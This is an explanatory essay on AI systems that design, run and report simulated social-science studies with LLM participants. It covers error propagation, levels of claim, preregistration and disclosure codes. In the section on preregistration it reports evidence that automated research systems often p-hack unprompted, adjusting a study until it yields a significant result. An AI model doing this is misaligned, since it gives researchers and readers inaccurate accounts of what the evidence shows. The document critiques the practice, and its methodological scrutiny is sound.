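# AI systems that run simulated social research: how they go wrong and how to audit them

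## What an automated social researcher does

An automated social researcher is an AI system that turns a question about people into a simulated study, runs the study, analyses the results and writes the report. Its main component is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. The LLM proposes hypotheses, writes code and drafts the report. It also takes the place of the people under study, with prompts instructing it to respond as a person would in a survey, an experiment or a small society. An LLM in that role is a simulated participant, and researchers often call a set of them a silicon sample.

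Researchers were simulating societies on computers long before LLMs. In an agent-based model, many actors follow rules and interact, and the researcher looks for group patterns that no single actor's rules specify. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, a standard example, simulated households moved according to the race of their neighbours, and segregated districts appeared even when every household tolerated a good deal of mixing. Schelling had to write the rule for moving himself. In newer systems, an LLM receives a description of a person and a situation, and its answer replaces the rule.

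### One question, from typed sentence to finished report

YuLan-OneSim, a social simulator from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University of China (RUC-GSAI), includes a toolkit called AI Social Researcher. The example in RUC-GSAI's *Research Workflow* starts from one typed sentence: "I want to study the impact of social media on political polarization."

That sentence specifies very little. "Polarisation" might mean that opinions drift apart or that camps come to dislike each other, and "social media" might mean a ranking algorithm or simply more contact with strangers. The toolkit passes the sentence to a chain of agents, each an LLM with a fixed instruction and one job. The first writes several narrower research questions, each with a scenario that a computer could simulate. The second compares the scenarios, picks one and justifies the choice in writing. The third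 expands the chosen scenario into an ODD protocol, the standard written description of an agent-based model. ODD stands for overview (the purpose, the actors and the variables that describe them), design concepts (such as how actors adapt or learn) and details (starting values, input data and anything else needed to rerun the model). According to RUC-GSAI's *Environment Design*, a fourth agent checks the protocol for completeness, clarity, consistency and feasibility only if the user asks.

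At this point the toolkit stops, and the user runs the simulation in the main YuLan-OneSim program, which produces numerical measures and plots. The user then calls the toolkit again. An analysis agent reads the ODD protocol, the code that computes the measures, and the plots, and writes up its findings. As RUC-GSAI's *Report Generation* describes, another agent turns these findings into an outline with the usual academic sections, the LLM fills in the sections one by one, and a typesetting program produces a PDF. A reviewer agent can criticise the draft and trigger a revision, though this step is also optional. In RUC-GSAI's *Usage Examples*, a setting of three iterations produces one draft and two revisions.

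The documented inputs to the analysis agent don't include the simulated participants' answers, so the findings in the PDF rest on summary measures and charts of those measures. The outline also has a place for related work, although none of the listed inputs is a publication.

### The first design: a causal model as the blueprint

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, had automated the same sequence a year before YuLan-OneSim, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Manning, Zhu and Horton (2026), in *Automated social science*, later published the work at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. Their remedy for the vagueness of a typed question was a structural causal model, a set of equations that state which variables cause which. In its simplest form, with an outcome *y* and causes *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, it is one line:

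*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + *e*

Each coefficient *b* is how much a one-unit increase in that cause changes the outcome, *b*₀ is a constant, and *e* represents everything else that affects the outcome.

For their first experiment, the researchers typed only "two people bargaining over a mug". The system chose whether a deal occurs as the outcome, and proposed three causes, which were the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller will take, and the seller's attachment to the mug. The equation relating these causes to the outcome determines most of the remaining design. Each cause has to vary, so the system writes buyers with nine different budgets between $3 and $25, and sellers with nine minimum prices and five degrees of attachment. Running every combination takes 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 conversations. Two separately prompted LLMs play the buyer and seller and take turns to speak. After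 every statement, another LLM reads the transcript and judges whether the conversation should go on, up to a limit of twenty statements. The system then uses a question fixed in advance to record whether the two agreed on a price. The analysis needs no further decisions, because the equation already specifies the regression.

The simulated pair reached a deal in half the runs. An extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the probability of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, an extra dollar on the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5, and one step up the attachment scale lowered it by 2.5 (p = 0.044). Manning and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results is surprising.

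Fixing the causes beforehand also guards against a common mistake in analysis. In the same 405 conversations, the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both affected how long the pair talked. Manning and colleagues then added whether a deal occurred to the regression as another cause of the conversation's length, as an analyst who did not know the design might. Both estimated effects shrank towards zero and lost statistical significance. The budget and the minimum price affect whether a deal occurs, so controlling for the deal distorts the estimates of their effects.

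If an LLM can play the buyer, a researcher might skip the simulation and ask it how the experiment will come out. Manning and colleagues tested this shortcut on an auction for a piece of art, with three bidders and seven possible budgets each, which makes 343 runs. Auction theory predicts that the price will settle at the second-highest valuation. They compared four ways of predicting the simulated prices, which averaged about $187. The last column below shows the square root of each method's mean squared error, which expresses the typical error in dollars.

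| Prediction of the simulated auction price | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, given only a description of the experiment | 8,628 | $93 |
| LLM, given also the equation fitted to the other runs | 1,505 | $39 |
| The fitted equation by itself | 725 | $27 |
| Auction theory | 128 | $11 |

Having the LLM guess the results in advance did no better on effect sizes. It guessed twelve coefficients across four experiments (the mug, the auction, a bail hearing and a job interview) and got ten of the signs right. But its guesses were on average 13.2 times too large, or 5.3 times too large with the worst guess excluded.

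So the simulations did yield something that a direct question did not. But all of these comparisons use the simulation as the standard, and no human bidders took part. The close fit with auction theory is also weaker evidence than it looks, because simulated bidders who drop out above the maximum set in their prompts will push the price to the second-highest budget more or less automatically. The agreement shows that the simulated participants followed their instructions and that the auction procedure worked. The comparison also leaves out 80 of the 343 auctions, which hit the twenty-statement limit before the bidding ended.

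The auction also shows that the system can fit an equation of the wrong form without flagging the problem. The researchers themselves had chosen the three budgets as the causes, and the system returned three highly significant coefficients of 0.35, 0.29 and 0.31. With the second-highest budget as the only cause, the same data give a coefficient of 0.912, and the equation accounts for almost 98% of the variance.

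### How YuLan-OneSim and S-Researcher build a study

Manning and colleagues simulated conversations among two to four people. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *YuLan-OneSim*, aimed to simulate whole populations, and built each simulation from an ODD protocol instead of a causal equation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, built S-Researcher on the same simulator. A protocol in prose can describe far more than a linear equation can, but it does not by itself specify which comparison answers the research question or which statistic to compute.

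In the 2025 system, the first agent writes three to five candidate questions with their scenarios. An evaluation agent scores each scenario from 1 to 10 on six criteria: feasibility of the simulation, manageable complexity, research value, design of the actors, definition of the parameters, and potential insight. A scenario can score highest largely because it is easy to simulate, and none of the criteria covers whether LLMs are likely to behave like people in the situation or whether human data exist to check the results against.

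The user gives S-Researcher a research question and a short scenario, and an agent recommends one of three modes of reasoning. Induction means running the simulation and looking for regularities. Deduction means testing rival hypotheses against each other. Abduction means starting from a puzzling observation and varying the candidate causes one at a time. The user can overrule the recommendation.

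A user can develop the protocol in conversation with an agent. In an example from the YuLan-OneSim paper, a user wants to study job seekers and employers, and the agent asks which phenomena matter and which attributes the actors should have. The user lists skills, education, experience and salary expectations for the job seekers, and hiring criteria, screening methods and biases for the employers. The agent's next draft adds job preferences for the job seekers and type of industry for the employers. Both additions are sensible, and the user can remove them. In the fully automatic mode, there is no user to answer questions, so an LLM has to fill all such gaps.

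S-Researcher adds an experimental design to the protocol. One agent sets the control and treatment groups, the number of repetitions, the random seeds and the statistical tests. Another modifies the profiles of the simulated participants in each treatment group. In a deductive study, each group receives the decision logic of one hypothesis, so its participants behave as that hypothesis prescribes. The simulation therefore cannot confirm the hypothesis on its own, and testing it requires comparing each group's output with data from outside the simulation.

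The system generates a behaviour graph from the protocol before it writes the code. Each node is an action that one type of actor can take, and each arrow is an event through which one action triggers another. In the job market, a job seeker evaluates postings and applies, and the application triggers the employer's action of screening candidates. The system checks mechanically that every action lies on a path from the start of the simulation to its end, since otherwise the action could never occur. An LLM then compares the graph with the ODD protocol. If the graph fails either check, the system generates it again.

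The system generates code one graph node at a time. The LLM fills in a template for each action, then inspects the complete program and repairs the faults it finds. Wang and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, each scenario took an average of about six minutes and 570 lines of code. The system also uses the protocol to write the code for the measures. In the polarisation example, that code would determine what counts as polarisation.

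The system then creates the simulated participants. An LLM lists their attributes, and the values are either chosen by the LLM or drawn at random within set ranges. The network of relationships is also random, apart from a check that nobody is isolated. These profiles don't describe an actual population unless a researcher loads real data instead. Each participant also has a memory of earlier events and a planning method, such as step-by-step reasoning or a prompt to consider what others are thinking. These choices are part of the configuration, which is the complete set of choices for one simulation: model, settings, prompt wording, profiles, memory and rules of interaction.

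YuLan-OneSim can also retrain the LLM that generates its participants' responses. A verifier scores each response, a second component explains the score, and a third rewrites responses that fall below a threshold. People or LLMs can fill these roles. The LLM then trains on the rewritten responses. In the S-Researcher paper, Wang and colleagues report that four rounds raised two small models' scores by 27.4% and 19.8% under the better of two training methods. An LLM judge gave these scores, and the experiment did not measure whether the responses became closer to what people do.

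After the run, S-Researcher's agents summarise the output, draw up an analysis plan, choose from a registry of more than forty statistical methods and produce figures. A review agent comments until it rates the findings as coherent and well supported. In Manning and colleagues' work, by contrast, the regression was fixed before the first conversation. S-Researcher also sets some tests in advance, but an agent writes the plan that names the questions and target measures after it has received a summary of the data.

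Other agents then outline and write the report, and a reviewer agent scores it from 0 to 5 on technical rigour, clarity, validation and writing quality. The system rewrites and rescores any section below the threshold until every score passes. The 2025 version works in much the same way but scores insight, structure, content and utility. Neither paper describes a reviewer that reruns the simulation or goes back to individual responses, so a weak section may well pass because its prose has improved.

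### Where a human can intervene

A researcher can change nearly all of this by hand. Before launch, according to RUC-GSAI's *Custom Scenario Development*, they can add or remove types of actor, redraw the behaviour graph, inspect the code behind any node, edit attributes, replace the generated profiles with real data, and choose the LLM and the number of cycles. While the simulation runs, they can alter a profile, broadcast news to everyone or interview a single participant. They can also use only S-Researcher's analysis and report stages, with their own data.

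These interventions are optional. A user of the AI Social Researcher can go from topic to protocol with one command, without opening a file. The toolkit can save intermediate files for debugging, including the list of rejected candidate questions, which an auditor would also want.

The tool in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reconstructs the protocol of a published study, and a researcher corrects and approves the reconstruction before any simulated participant responds. Twelve doctoral-level social scientists each tried it on a study they already knew. Together they reviewed 98 flagged issues, about eight per study, though some may have been trivial. They found the tool useful for understanding protocols and for rehearsing a study before collecting human data, but stressed that simulated results cannot substitute for human evidence.

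### Related systems, and one that recruits people

AgentSociety 2, which Jinghua Piao and colleagues released in 2026, places an "AI Social Scientist" and "Silicon Participants" in one shared workspace. According to its documentation, human researchers set the question, review designs and interpret the evidence. The workflow runs from a literature search, which the YuLan-OneSim toolkit lacks, through hypothesis, configuration, simulation and analysis to a paper. AgentSociety 2's *Research Skills* recommends checking that the configuration files are in order before a run, and that the replay data, a step-by-step record of the simulation, exist before the analysis. These checks catch missing or broken files but would not catch a well-formed configuration for the wrong experiment.

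*MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) uses social simulation to provide fresh material for programs that write research papers automatically. Such programs tend to work from the existing literature, and their papers often lack insight. MASS steers the simulated participants with goals and social norms, seeds their memories from a dataset of human behaviour, and lets the memories fade along a forgetting curve. Liu and Xiong report that the resulting papers scored 6.81% higher in overall quality than those of the underlying LLMs, and 17.19% higher in insight than those of strong competing systems. These scores rate the papers and don't establish that their claims about people are true.

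*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that automates the research but still uses human participants. It has two nested loops. The outer loop picks the test items on which rival theories' predictions differ most and posts the experiment on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The inner loop fits each theory, written as a small statistical program, to the participants' answers. A critic agent looks for patterns that the best theory misses, and a theorist agent proposes new theories.

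The system studied why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others, running nine automated experiments that collected 23,104 responses from 359 people. It also ran new human experiments on how listeners work out which object a speaker means, and used an existing dataset for a third task, generalising from example numbers. In all three areas, its theories predicted human answers better than leading theories from the literature. Prystawski and colleagues had first tested the method on artificial data generated from a known theory, and it found theories close to the right one. The system's best theory of randomness is much more complicated than its rivals, with 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person. Because the respondents are real people, there is no question of whether the data resemble human behaviour. However, the system can study only what people can do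 in a short online task, which excludes a labour market or an election.

### The promised gains

The case for simulated participants rests on cost, scale and reach. Manning and colleagues' four experiments took about five hours and cost a little over $1,000. Their system can export every decision and transcript in one file for others to inspect or rerun. A round of interaction with about 100,000 simulated participants took YuLan-OneSim roughly 100 minutes in 2025, and the 2026 paper gives 59 minutes. RUC-GSAI's *Overview* states that the aim is to free researchers from writing protocols, configuration and writing reports so they can concentrate on ideas and interpretation. Social scientists who cannot program can build a simulation by describing it. They can also try conditions that would be too expensive or unethical with people.

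These gains make studies easier to produce, whether or not their findings are correct. A researcher who can try a hundred configurations in an afternoon can test a finding's robustness, meaning whether it survives reasonable changes of configuration, or can keep only the configuration that gave the desired answer.

### Where an error can enter and pass on

Each stage takes the output of the previous one as given. Wang and colleagues warn that early errors in a simulation can accumulate and grow as it runs, and the same can happen while a study is being built. When the S-Researcher team removed the check on the behaviour graph, the rated quality of the finished code fell by 19.4%, because faults in the graph carried over into the code.

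| Stage | What it hands on | Error that can enter | Why the next stage may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | One scenario | The scenario tests something other than the typed question | Later checks compare the work with the protocol, not with the user's sentence |
| ODD protocol | A written specification | The LLM fills a gap with an assumption that drives the result | The assumption looks just like something the user asked for |
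| Graph and code | A working program | A logical fault, or a measure that computes the wrong thing | The program still runs from start to end |
| Participants | Profiles and prompts | The profiles match no real population, or the prompt dictates the behaviour under study | The simulator accepts any profile in the right format |
| Simulation | Responses and summary measures | The LLM responds unlike people, or runs break off early | The text is fluent, and averages hide the missing runs |
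| Analysis | Findings in prose | An unsuitable test, or a comparison chosen after the data came in | The reviewer agent receives the chosen analysis without the alternatives |
| Report | A PDF | A verdict stronger than the estimate behind it | The reviewer agent scores the text |

Careful human authors make some of these errors too. Manning and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2024 paper that a remorseful defendant received lower bail, but in the results section they call the effect of remorse unclear (p = 0.056). In the second of Auto-Psych's three runs on randomness, a bug in the score for comparing theories eliminated six of the eight theories that should have carried over to the next experiment. The run continued without them, and Prystawski and colleagues disclose the loss in a footnote.

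## Deciding what the study may claim before it runs

An audit checks whether a study's evidence supports its claims, and it is done by someone or something other than the system that ran the study. It has to start with the claim, because evidence that is ample for one claim can be useless for another. For example, if a simulation shows two political camps drifting apart on a social network, that may well justify an experiment with real users, but it doesn't justify telling a platform to redesign its feed.

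The claim also has to come before the results. Otherwise, an LLM writing the report can choose whichever claim the results seem to favour and present it as the original aim.

### Three levels of claim

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of claim. An exploratory probe suggests a hypothesis or illustrates something that might happen. A claim about a mechanism explains why a collective outcome arises. Policy guidance evaluates an intervention, such as a new moderation rule. Each level needs stronger evidence of robustness than the one before.

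The sentence about social media and political polarisation typed into YuLan-OneSim's toolkit could lead to a claim at any level. The table narrows this to the question of whether ranking a feed by popularity drives political camps apart, and applies Ye and colleagues' requirements to it.

| Level | The claim written out | Robustness evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory probe | Popularity ranking can drive simulated users apart, so the effect is worth testing on people | The effect does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model |
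| Mechanism | Popularity ranking drives camps apart because users stop seeing posts from the other side | The effect and its supposed cause both survive changes to profiles, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measures |
| Policy guidance | A platform that drops popularity ranking will reduce polarisation among its users | The strictest version of these checks, because readers may take a simulated effect for a forecast |

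A claim about why a result occurs can fail even when the result itself is stable. Ye and colleagues describe a simulation in which clusters of like-minded users form in every run, but many participants end up in different clusters each time. The researcher can report that clusters form, but the simulation doesn't yet provide reliable evidence of why.

A study also needs more evidence when the stakes are higher or the simulation is more open-ended. A game with fixed payoffs constrains its participants far more than a social network where they can post anything.

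Ye and colleagues' audit card has the researcher state the claim first, then list the configuration changes to test and what would count as the claim surviving them. The researcher also decides which changes are relevant to the claim. How strongly users cluster with like-minded contacts is a real social condition, so a finding that holds only in some networks has a limited scope, whereas one that vanishes when profiles change from prose to a table is an artefact of the implementation. Researchers should classify the changes before the run, because afterwards they could excuse almost any failure as a limit of scope.

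Passing such an audit shows only that a result is stable. An LLM with a consistent bias can give the same wrong answer under every prompt, and Ye and colleagues describe robustness as a test of whether a finding is worth checking against reality. Validity, or how well a study supports its claim about people, also requires human reference data, meaning responses from real people to the same or a comparable study. The three levels don't specify how much human data each claim needs.

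### The dispute over what simulations can support

Researchers disagree about whether simulated participants can take a study beyond the first level. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They name five problems, all of which they consider tractable: simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, lean towards pleasing the user, can look human while coming from unhuman processes, and may go wrong in unfamiliar settings.

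Anthis and colleagues' best argument is that crude methods have already worked fairly well. Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simple prompt and had it predict the treatment effects in 70 survey experiments. It scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84% for lay people. Most studies have used only a small fraction of the available techniques, and they rely on models trained as helpful assistants, which are more agreeable than people. A model tuned for simulation could do better. For now, though, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for pilots and exploratory work, where a false positive does less harm.

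They also note that Hewitt's team did not report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which is where a simulation would be most useful. Using a newer model doesn't automatically close this gap in the evidence. Hewitt says in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) that newer models are harder to vet, because their training data include more of the published studies and some can search the web.

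Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed agent-based models that use LLMs and concluded that validation is a key weakness of the field. Critics of older agent-based models complained that the actors were unrealistic and that modellers rarely showed that their models matched the world. LLMs could make the actors more realistic, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that they may make validation harder, because an LLM is a black box that is difficult to interpret, standardise or replicate. A critic can dispute Schelling's one-sentence rule for when a household moves, but nobody can write down the rule by which an LLM makes that decision.

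Anthis and colleagues reply that theoretical arguments can settle only so much and that the field needs rigorous tests. When the whole study can't be run with people, they propose testing individual components with people instead. This would help, but agent-based models exist largely to study what happens when the components interact, which separate tests don't check. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) still described the methods for validating such simulations as "nascent".

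The two sides are partly discussing different things. Much of the encouraging evidence comes from simulations of individuals answering questions, which are easy to compare with human answers. Larooij and Törnberg are concerned with simulated societies of interacting participants, which rarely have a measured human counterpart. An automated social researcher can produce either kind of study, and success with the first is little evidence of success with the second.

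A stricter view limits simulations to generating hypotheses, on the grounds that LLMs are not people, so even perfectly robust output is not evidence about people. Ye and colleagues answer that researchers already use simulations to assess platform rules and epidemic policy, and that a claim which survives a broad audit deserves more weight than one which doesn't. Existing use shows why standards are needed, but it doesn't make the method valid. The second point is right, but someone who holds the stricter view can accept it and treat robust findings as better hypotheses than fragile ones.

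In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) separate exploratory research from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. They argue that agreement between LLMs and people in past studies cannot rule out systematic error in the next one, so simulated responses alone cannot confirm a hypothesis about people. Simulated responses can contribute to a confirmatory study through statistical calibration, which combines them with a smaller human sample so that the simulation's errors do not bias the estimate. This position seems the best supported, and it is close to what Anthis and colleagues advise for current use. A study with no human data can therefore offer a probe or explain a mechanism inside its own simulation, but it should not present either as a finding about people.

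### Validate first, or simulate first

A researcher who can obtain human data has to decide whether to use them before or after the simulation. Under *validate-then-simulate*, the researcher first shows that the LLM reproduces known human results, then relies on it in a related setting where human data are missing. For example, some researchers found that LLMs reproduced the main effects in trust games and proposed using LLMs to study human trust more broadly. Under *simulate-then-validate*, the researcher first uses the simulation to help choose a hypothesis or design, then tests it on people.

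Validating first has more potential, because it could extend research to groups who are hard to recruit or to people in the past. But researchers validate the LLM on different questions from the ones they later use it to answer. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 experiments. LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human samples. A researcher who had validated an LLM only on well-known positive findings would have missed this second problem.

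For a claim about people, it is safer to simulate first and then test on humans, because the human test can expose a false lead if the LLM is wrong. The main risk is that the simulation shows no effect and the researcher drops a real one without testing it. Hewitt told Miller that he would simulate first when designing a study on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines, and would use the results to supplement his intuition.

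### What to fix before the first run

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for studies in which LLMs are the participants. The table adapts the template to the feed example, with invented entries.

| Item | Entry for the feed study |
|---|---|
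| Hypothesis and level of claim | Popularity ranking increases the distance between camps; exploratory probe |
| Estimand: the exact quantity to estimate | Distance between the camps' average opinions on a seven-point scale after 30 rounds, popularity ranking minus chronological order |
| Models | Three models from different developers, with exact versions, settings and dates of access |
| Prompts | The full wording of every instruction, profile and question |
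| Number of runs | 30 per feed type and model, with each run counting as one observation |
| Exclusions | One retry after a refused or unreadable answer, then drop it; report unfinished runs separately |
| Rule for the verdict | Supported if the 95% interval lies above 0.2 points in all three models; not supported if it lies below 0.2 in all three; otherwise undecided |
| Pilot history | Every prompt and model tried so far, and what the results looked like |

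The verdict is the statement that a hypothesis is or is not supported, as distinct from the estimates behind it. In a simulated study, the rule for reaching it should include a minimum effect size, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs. For *n* runs in each group, the usual test statistic is

*z* = difference ÷ (standard deviation × √(2/*n*))

and a result is significant at the 5% level when *z* exceeds 1.96. Take a trivial difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. With 30 runs per group *z* is about 0.19, and with 5,000 it is 2.5. Few researchers could afford 5,000 human groups, but 5,000 simulated ones may be within reach.

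A study needs a rule for exclusions because every way of handling a refusal (dropping it, retrying, filling in a value or counting it as an answer) can change the result. Unfinished runs raise the same problem. Manning and colleagues left out the unfinished auctions, and a reader cannot tell how this affected their comparison with theory.

The plan also has to be written before the data are generated, so the part that S-Researcher's agent writes after receiving a summary of the output is not a preregistration. The run record (the saved prompts, responses, code, settings, intermediate outputs and failed attempts) should begin with the first pilot.

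### Why preregistration is weak when a run costs little

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. The chance that *k* independent tests all avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. For 20 tries, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.358 = 0.642, or about 64%.

At a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive passes 50% at 14 tries and reaches 99.4% at 100. The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tries. For 20 tries, each test then uses a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, and the overall chance falls back to 4.9%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming in advance the set of tests that will share one error rate. The correction works only if the researcher counts every try, including the abandoned ones.

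Recruitment and payment limit how many versions of a study researchers can run with human participants. Vaccaro points out that running another simulated configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, while the number of defensible configurations runs into the thousands. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites evidence that automated research systems often p-hack without human direction, adjusting a study until it gives a significant result.

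The 64% figure assumes that tries are independent and that errors are due only to chance. Tries that share a model and design tend to err together, which lowers the figure. A bigger problem is that configurations differ systematically. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a study on anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check. A configuration chosen this way may well give the same result when rerun, unlike a fluke in a human sample.

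Ordinary preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to the plan. Thomas and colleagues argue that this condition doesn't hold when the study uses an LLM that is already available. A researcher can run the whole study privately, find a configuration that gives the desired result, register it and run it again. The timestamp would be genuine and the plan would match the report exactly.

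### What could strengthen it

Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to report their pilot history. This helps when researchers are honest, since trying fifteen prompts is often a normal part of design, but an auditor has to trust the reported count unless the system automatically logs every attempt. *A validity-guided workflow* suggests registering in stages, so that researchers can develop prompts before committing to the main study.

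Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with precise rules for which future models qualify, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The team tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, LLMs looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before the public had such tools. In the other, LLMs judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer only about half the time. The team ran eleven configurations on 20 models and counted a configuration as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction. Successful hacks failed on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

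They then preregistered their own experiment and waited for a new model. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, six failed on the first eligible new one. Seven is a small sample, and the LLMs in these tasks were labelling text rather than simulating people. The method also offers little protection against a bias that most LLMs share. If they all tend to produce the effect predicted in textbooks, the next model will probably produce it too.

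For claims about people, the better safeguard is to register the simulation's prediction before anyone collects the human data. Even a researcher who reruns the simulation many times cannot fit it to answers that nobody has given yet. Anthis and colleagues encourage this, ideally alongside forecasts from human experts, though in 2025 they had not seen a study that did it.

### What the profession requires researchers to disclose

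Survey and market research bodies have begun to regulate simulated respondents, mostly through disclosure rules. In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the amended code, AI-generated responses are not "participants", and researchers should not describe such data as a poll or a survey. Researchers who release results must disclose how they generated the responses, how many humans answered, which tasks AI performed, and where people checked its output. AAPOR (2026) also told its members that it would replace the code's fixed five-year review with more frequent ones because AI is changing the field so quickly.

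In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) rates workflows that AI runs from end to end as "very high" risk, though it notes they are still rare. Its example statement for a study with 500 synthetic responses includes a warning that such data cannot yield a margin of error. Its list of enhanced disclosures covers the model version, settings, prompts, system-wide instructions, dates of use, known biases and code. The task force urges journals to make these disclosures a condition of publication, complementing any requirements of their own. Vaccaro asks journals, conferences and funders to make preregistration standard.

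The *International Code on Market, Opinion and Social Research and Data Analytics* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce and the research industry association ESOMAR, requires researchers to tell clients when they use AI, synthetic data or synthetic personas, and to state the extent of human oversight. They must make a similar disclosure on publication if the technology played a significant role. Clients can also request independent checks on the quality of data collection and preparation, which gives them a contractual basis for part of an audit. The 2026 edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for research agencies, added requirements for AI policies and monitoring, according to the Insights Association's *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*. A few organisations refuse synthetic data. FiftyPlusOne, for example, excludes synthetic responses from its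 polling averages and election forecasts, as it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*.

Neither the AAPOR code nor the ICC/ESOMAR code requires researchers to register a plan in advance or list the configurations they abandoned, so a researcher could try a hundred configurations, report one, and comply with both. Rothschild and colleagues generally exempt AI that helps draft questions or write the report, because readers can inspect the finished product. That reasoning makes sense for a questionnaire but works badly for an automated social researcher, because someone reading the final PDF cannot see what the user originally typed or how the system changed it.

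## Checking that the simulation asks the research question

Even with a careful plan, the program can test a different question from the one the researcher asked. Before the first run, an LLM turns the researcher's typed question into a scenario, a protocol, a behaviour graph, code and data, and each step can change its meaning. An auditor needs to trace four things through these steps: the construct (the concept under study), the measure that stands for it, the actors, and the rules assumed for their behaviour.

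### How the polarisation question can change

YuLan-OneSim comes with 50 ready-made scenarios, and the sentence about social media and polarisation could easily become the scenario on selective exposure. Wang and colleagues describe that scenario's goal as studying "how selective exposure leads to political polarization among groups". Voters choose news sources and adjust their preferences, and media entities supply political content that may favour one side. The scenario and protocol rows below follow that description. The last three rows are invented, but the system could produce similar ones.

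| Step | What the question has become | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Typed sentence | How does social media affect political polarisation? | |
| Scenario | How does choosing congenial news lead to polarisation? | The effect is now a premise, and news choice has replaced social media |
| Protocol | Voters pick among outlets and adjust their preferences | No platform ranks posts, and voters have no contact with each other |
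| Behaviour graph | Choose an outlet, read it, adjust preference | Every reading leads to an adjustment |
| Code | Polarisation is the variance of voters' preferences | The code picks one of several meanings of the word |
| Data | 100 voters, half on the left and half on the right | There are no moderates, and nobody ignores politics |

None of these rows contains a bug, but the simulation never ranks a feed, so its result can't help someone decide how to rank one. The drift is also likely to be toward familiar explanations. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that model structures generated by an LLM may reflect patterns in its training data rather than the system under study, and selective exposure is a textbook explanation of polarisation.

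The choice of measure alone can determine whether polarisation appears to rise or fall. Suppose five users hold an opinion of −1 and five hold +1, on a scale from −3 to +3. Polarisation is 1 whether we measure it as the variance of opinions or as their average distance from neutral. If all ten users then move to +3, the variance falls to 0 and the average distance rises to 3.

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found the same split across 991 runs of a simulated social network, nearly all with 100 participants. When the profiles made participants more agreeable, the variance of opinion fell by about 0.47 from a baseline of 1.26, but the average distance from neutral rose by about 0.21. Participants also largely stopped replying across the divide, with 25 of 598 replies crossing it, compared with 72 of 435 at baseline. Whether agreeable societies count as more polarised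 depends on which of these measures the code computes.

An assumed rule can also build the result into the simulation. Bin Tareaf's feed favoured posts by people with similar opinions, so it relied on the same variable as the polarisation measures. In a rerun of ten conditions without that rule, 33 of 36 effects kept their direction, which suggests that the feed had not produced them. The question that recorded opinions could also have influenced the results, because it reminded participants of their previous answer and of the average post they had seen. Without the reminders, 29 of 36 effects kept their direction. The main findings held, but the reminders had kept opinions closer to the middle.

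Some choices never appear in the protocol. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) point out in *ODD+LLM* that YuLan-OneSim's protocols don't specify which LLM runs, how the program assembles each prompt, or how it turns a reply into an action. Code templates and settings determine these later. To see how much such details matter, they rebuilt a published game in which 24 participants meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same letter. The original prompt has the LLM predict a player's choice as an outside observer. When they instead addressed the LLM as the player, as most programmers would by default, the share of runs that settled on the letter M rose from 0.35 to 1.00, and agreement came three times faster. They used a different LLM from the original study, so this is evidence that their reconstruction is sensitive to the prompt's wording, but it doesn't show that the original result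 was wrong.

They also reviewed 28 published simulations and judged whether an outsider could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked files. In 77% of cases, the outsider would have to guess details of how the program builds prompts and reads replies. No paper fully specified its main call to the LLM.

### What the automatic checks catch

YuLan-OneSim checks the graph's structure, whether the graph matches the protocol, and the code. Each check is for a different fault, and the polarisation example would pass all three.

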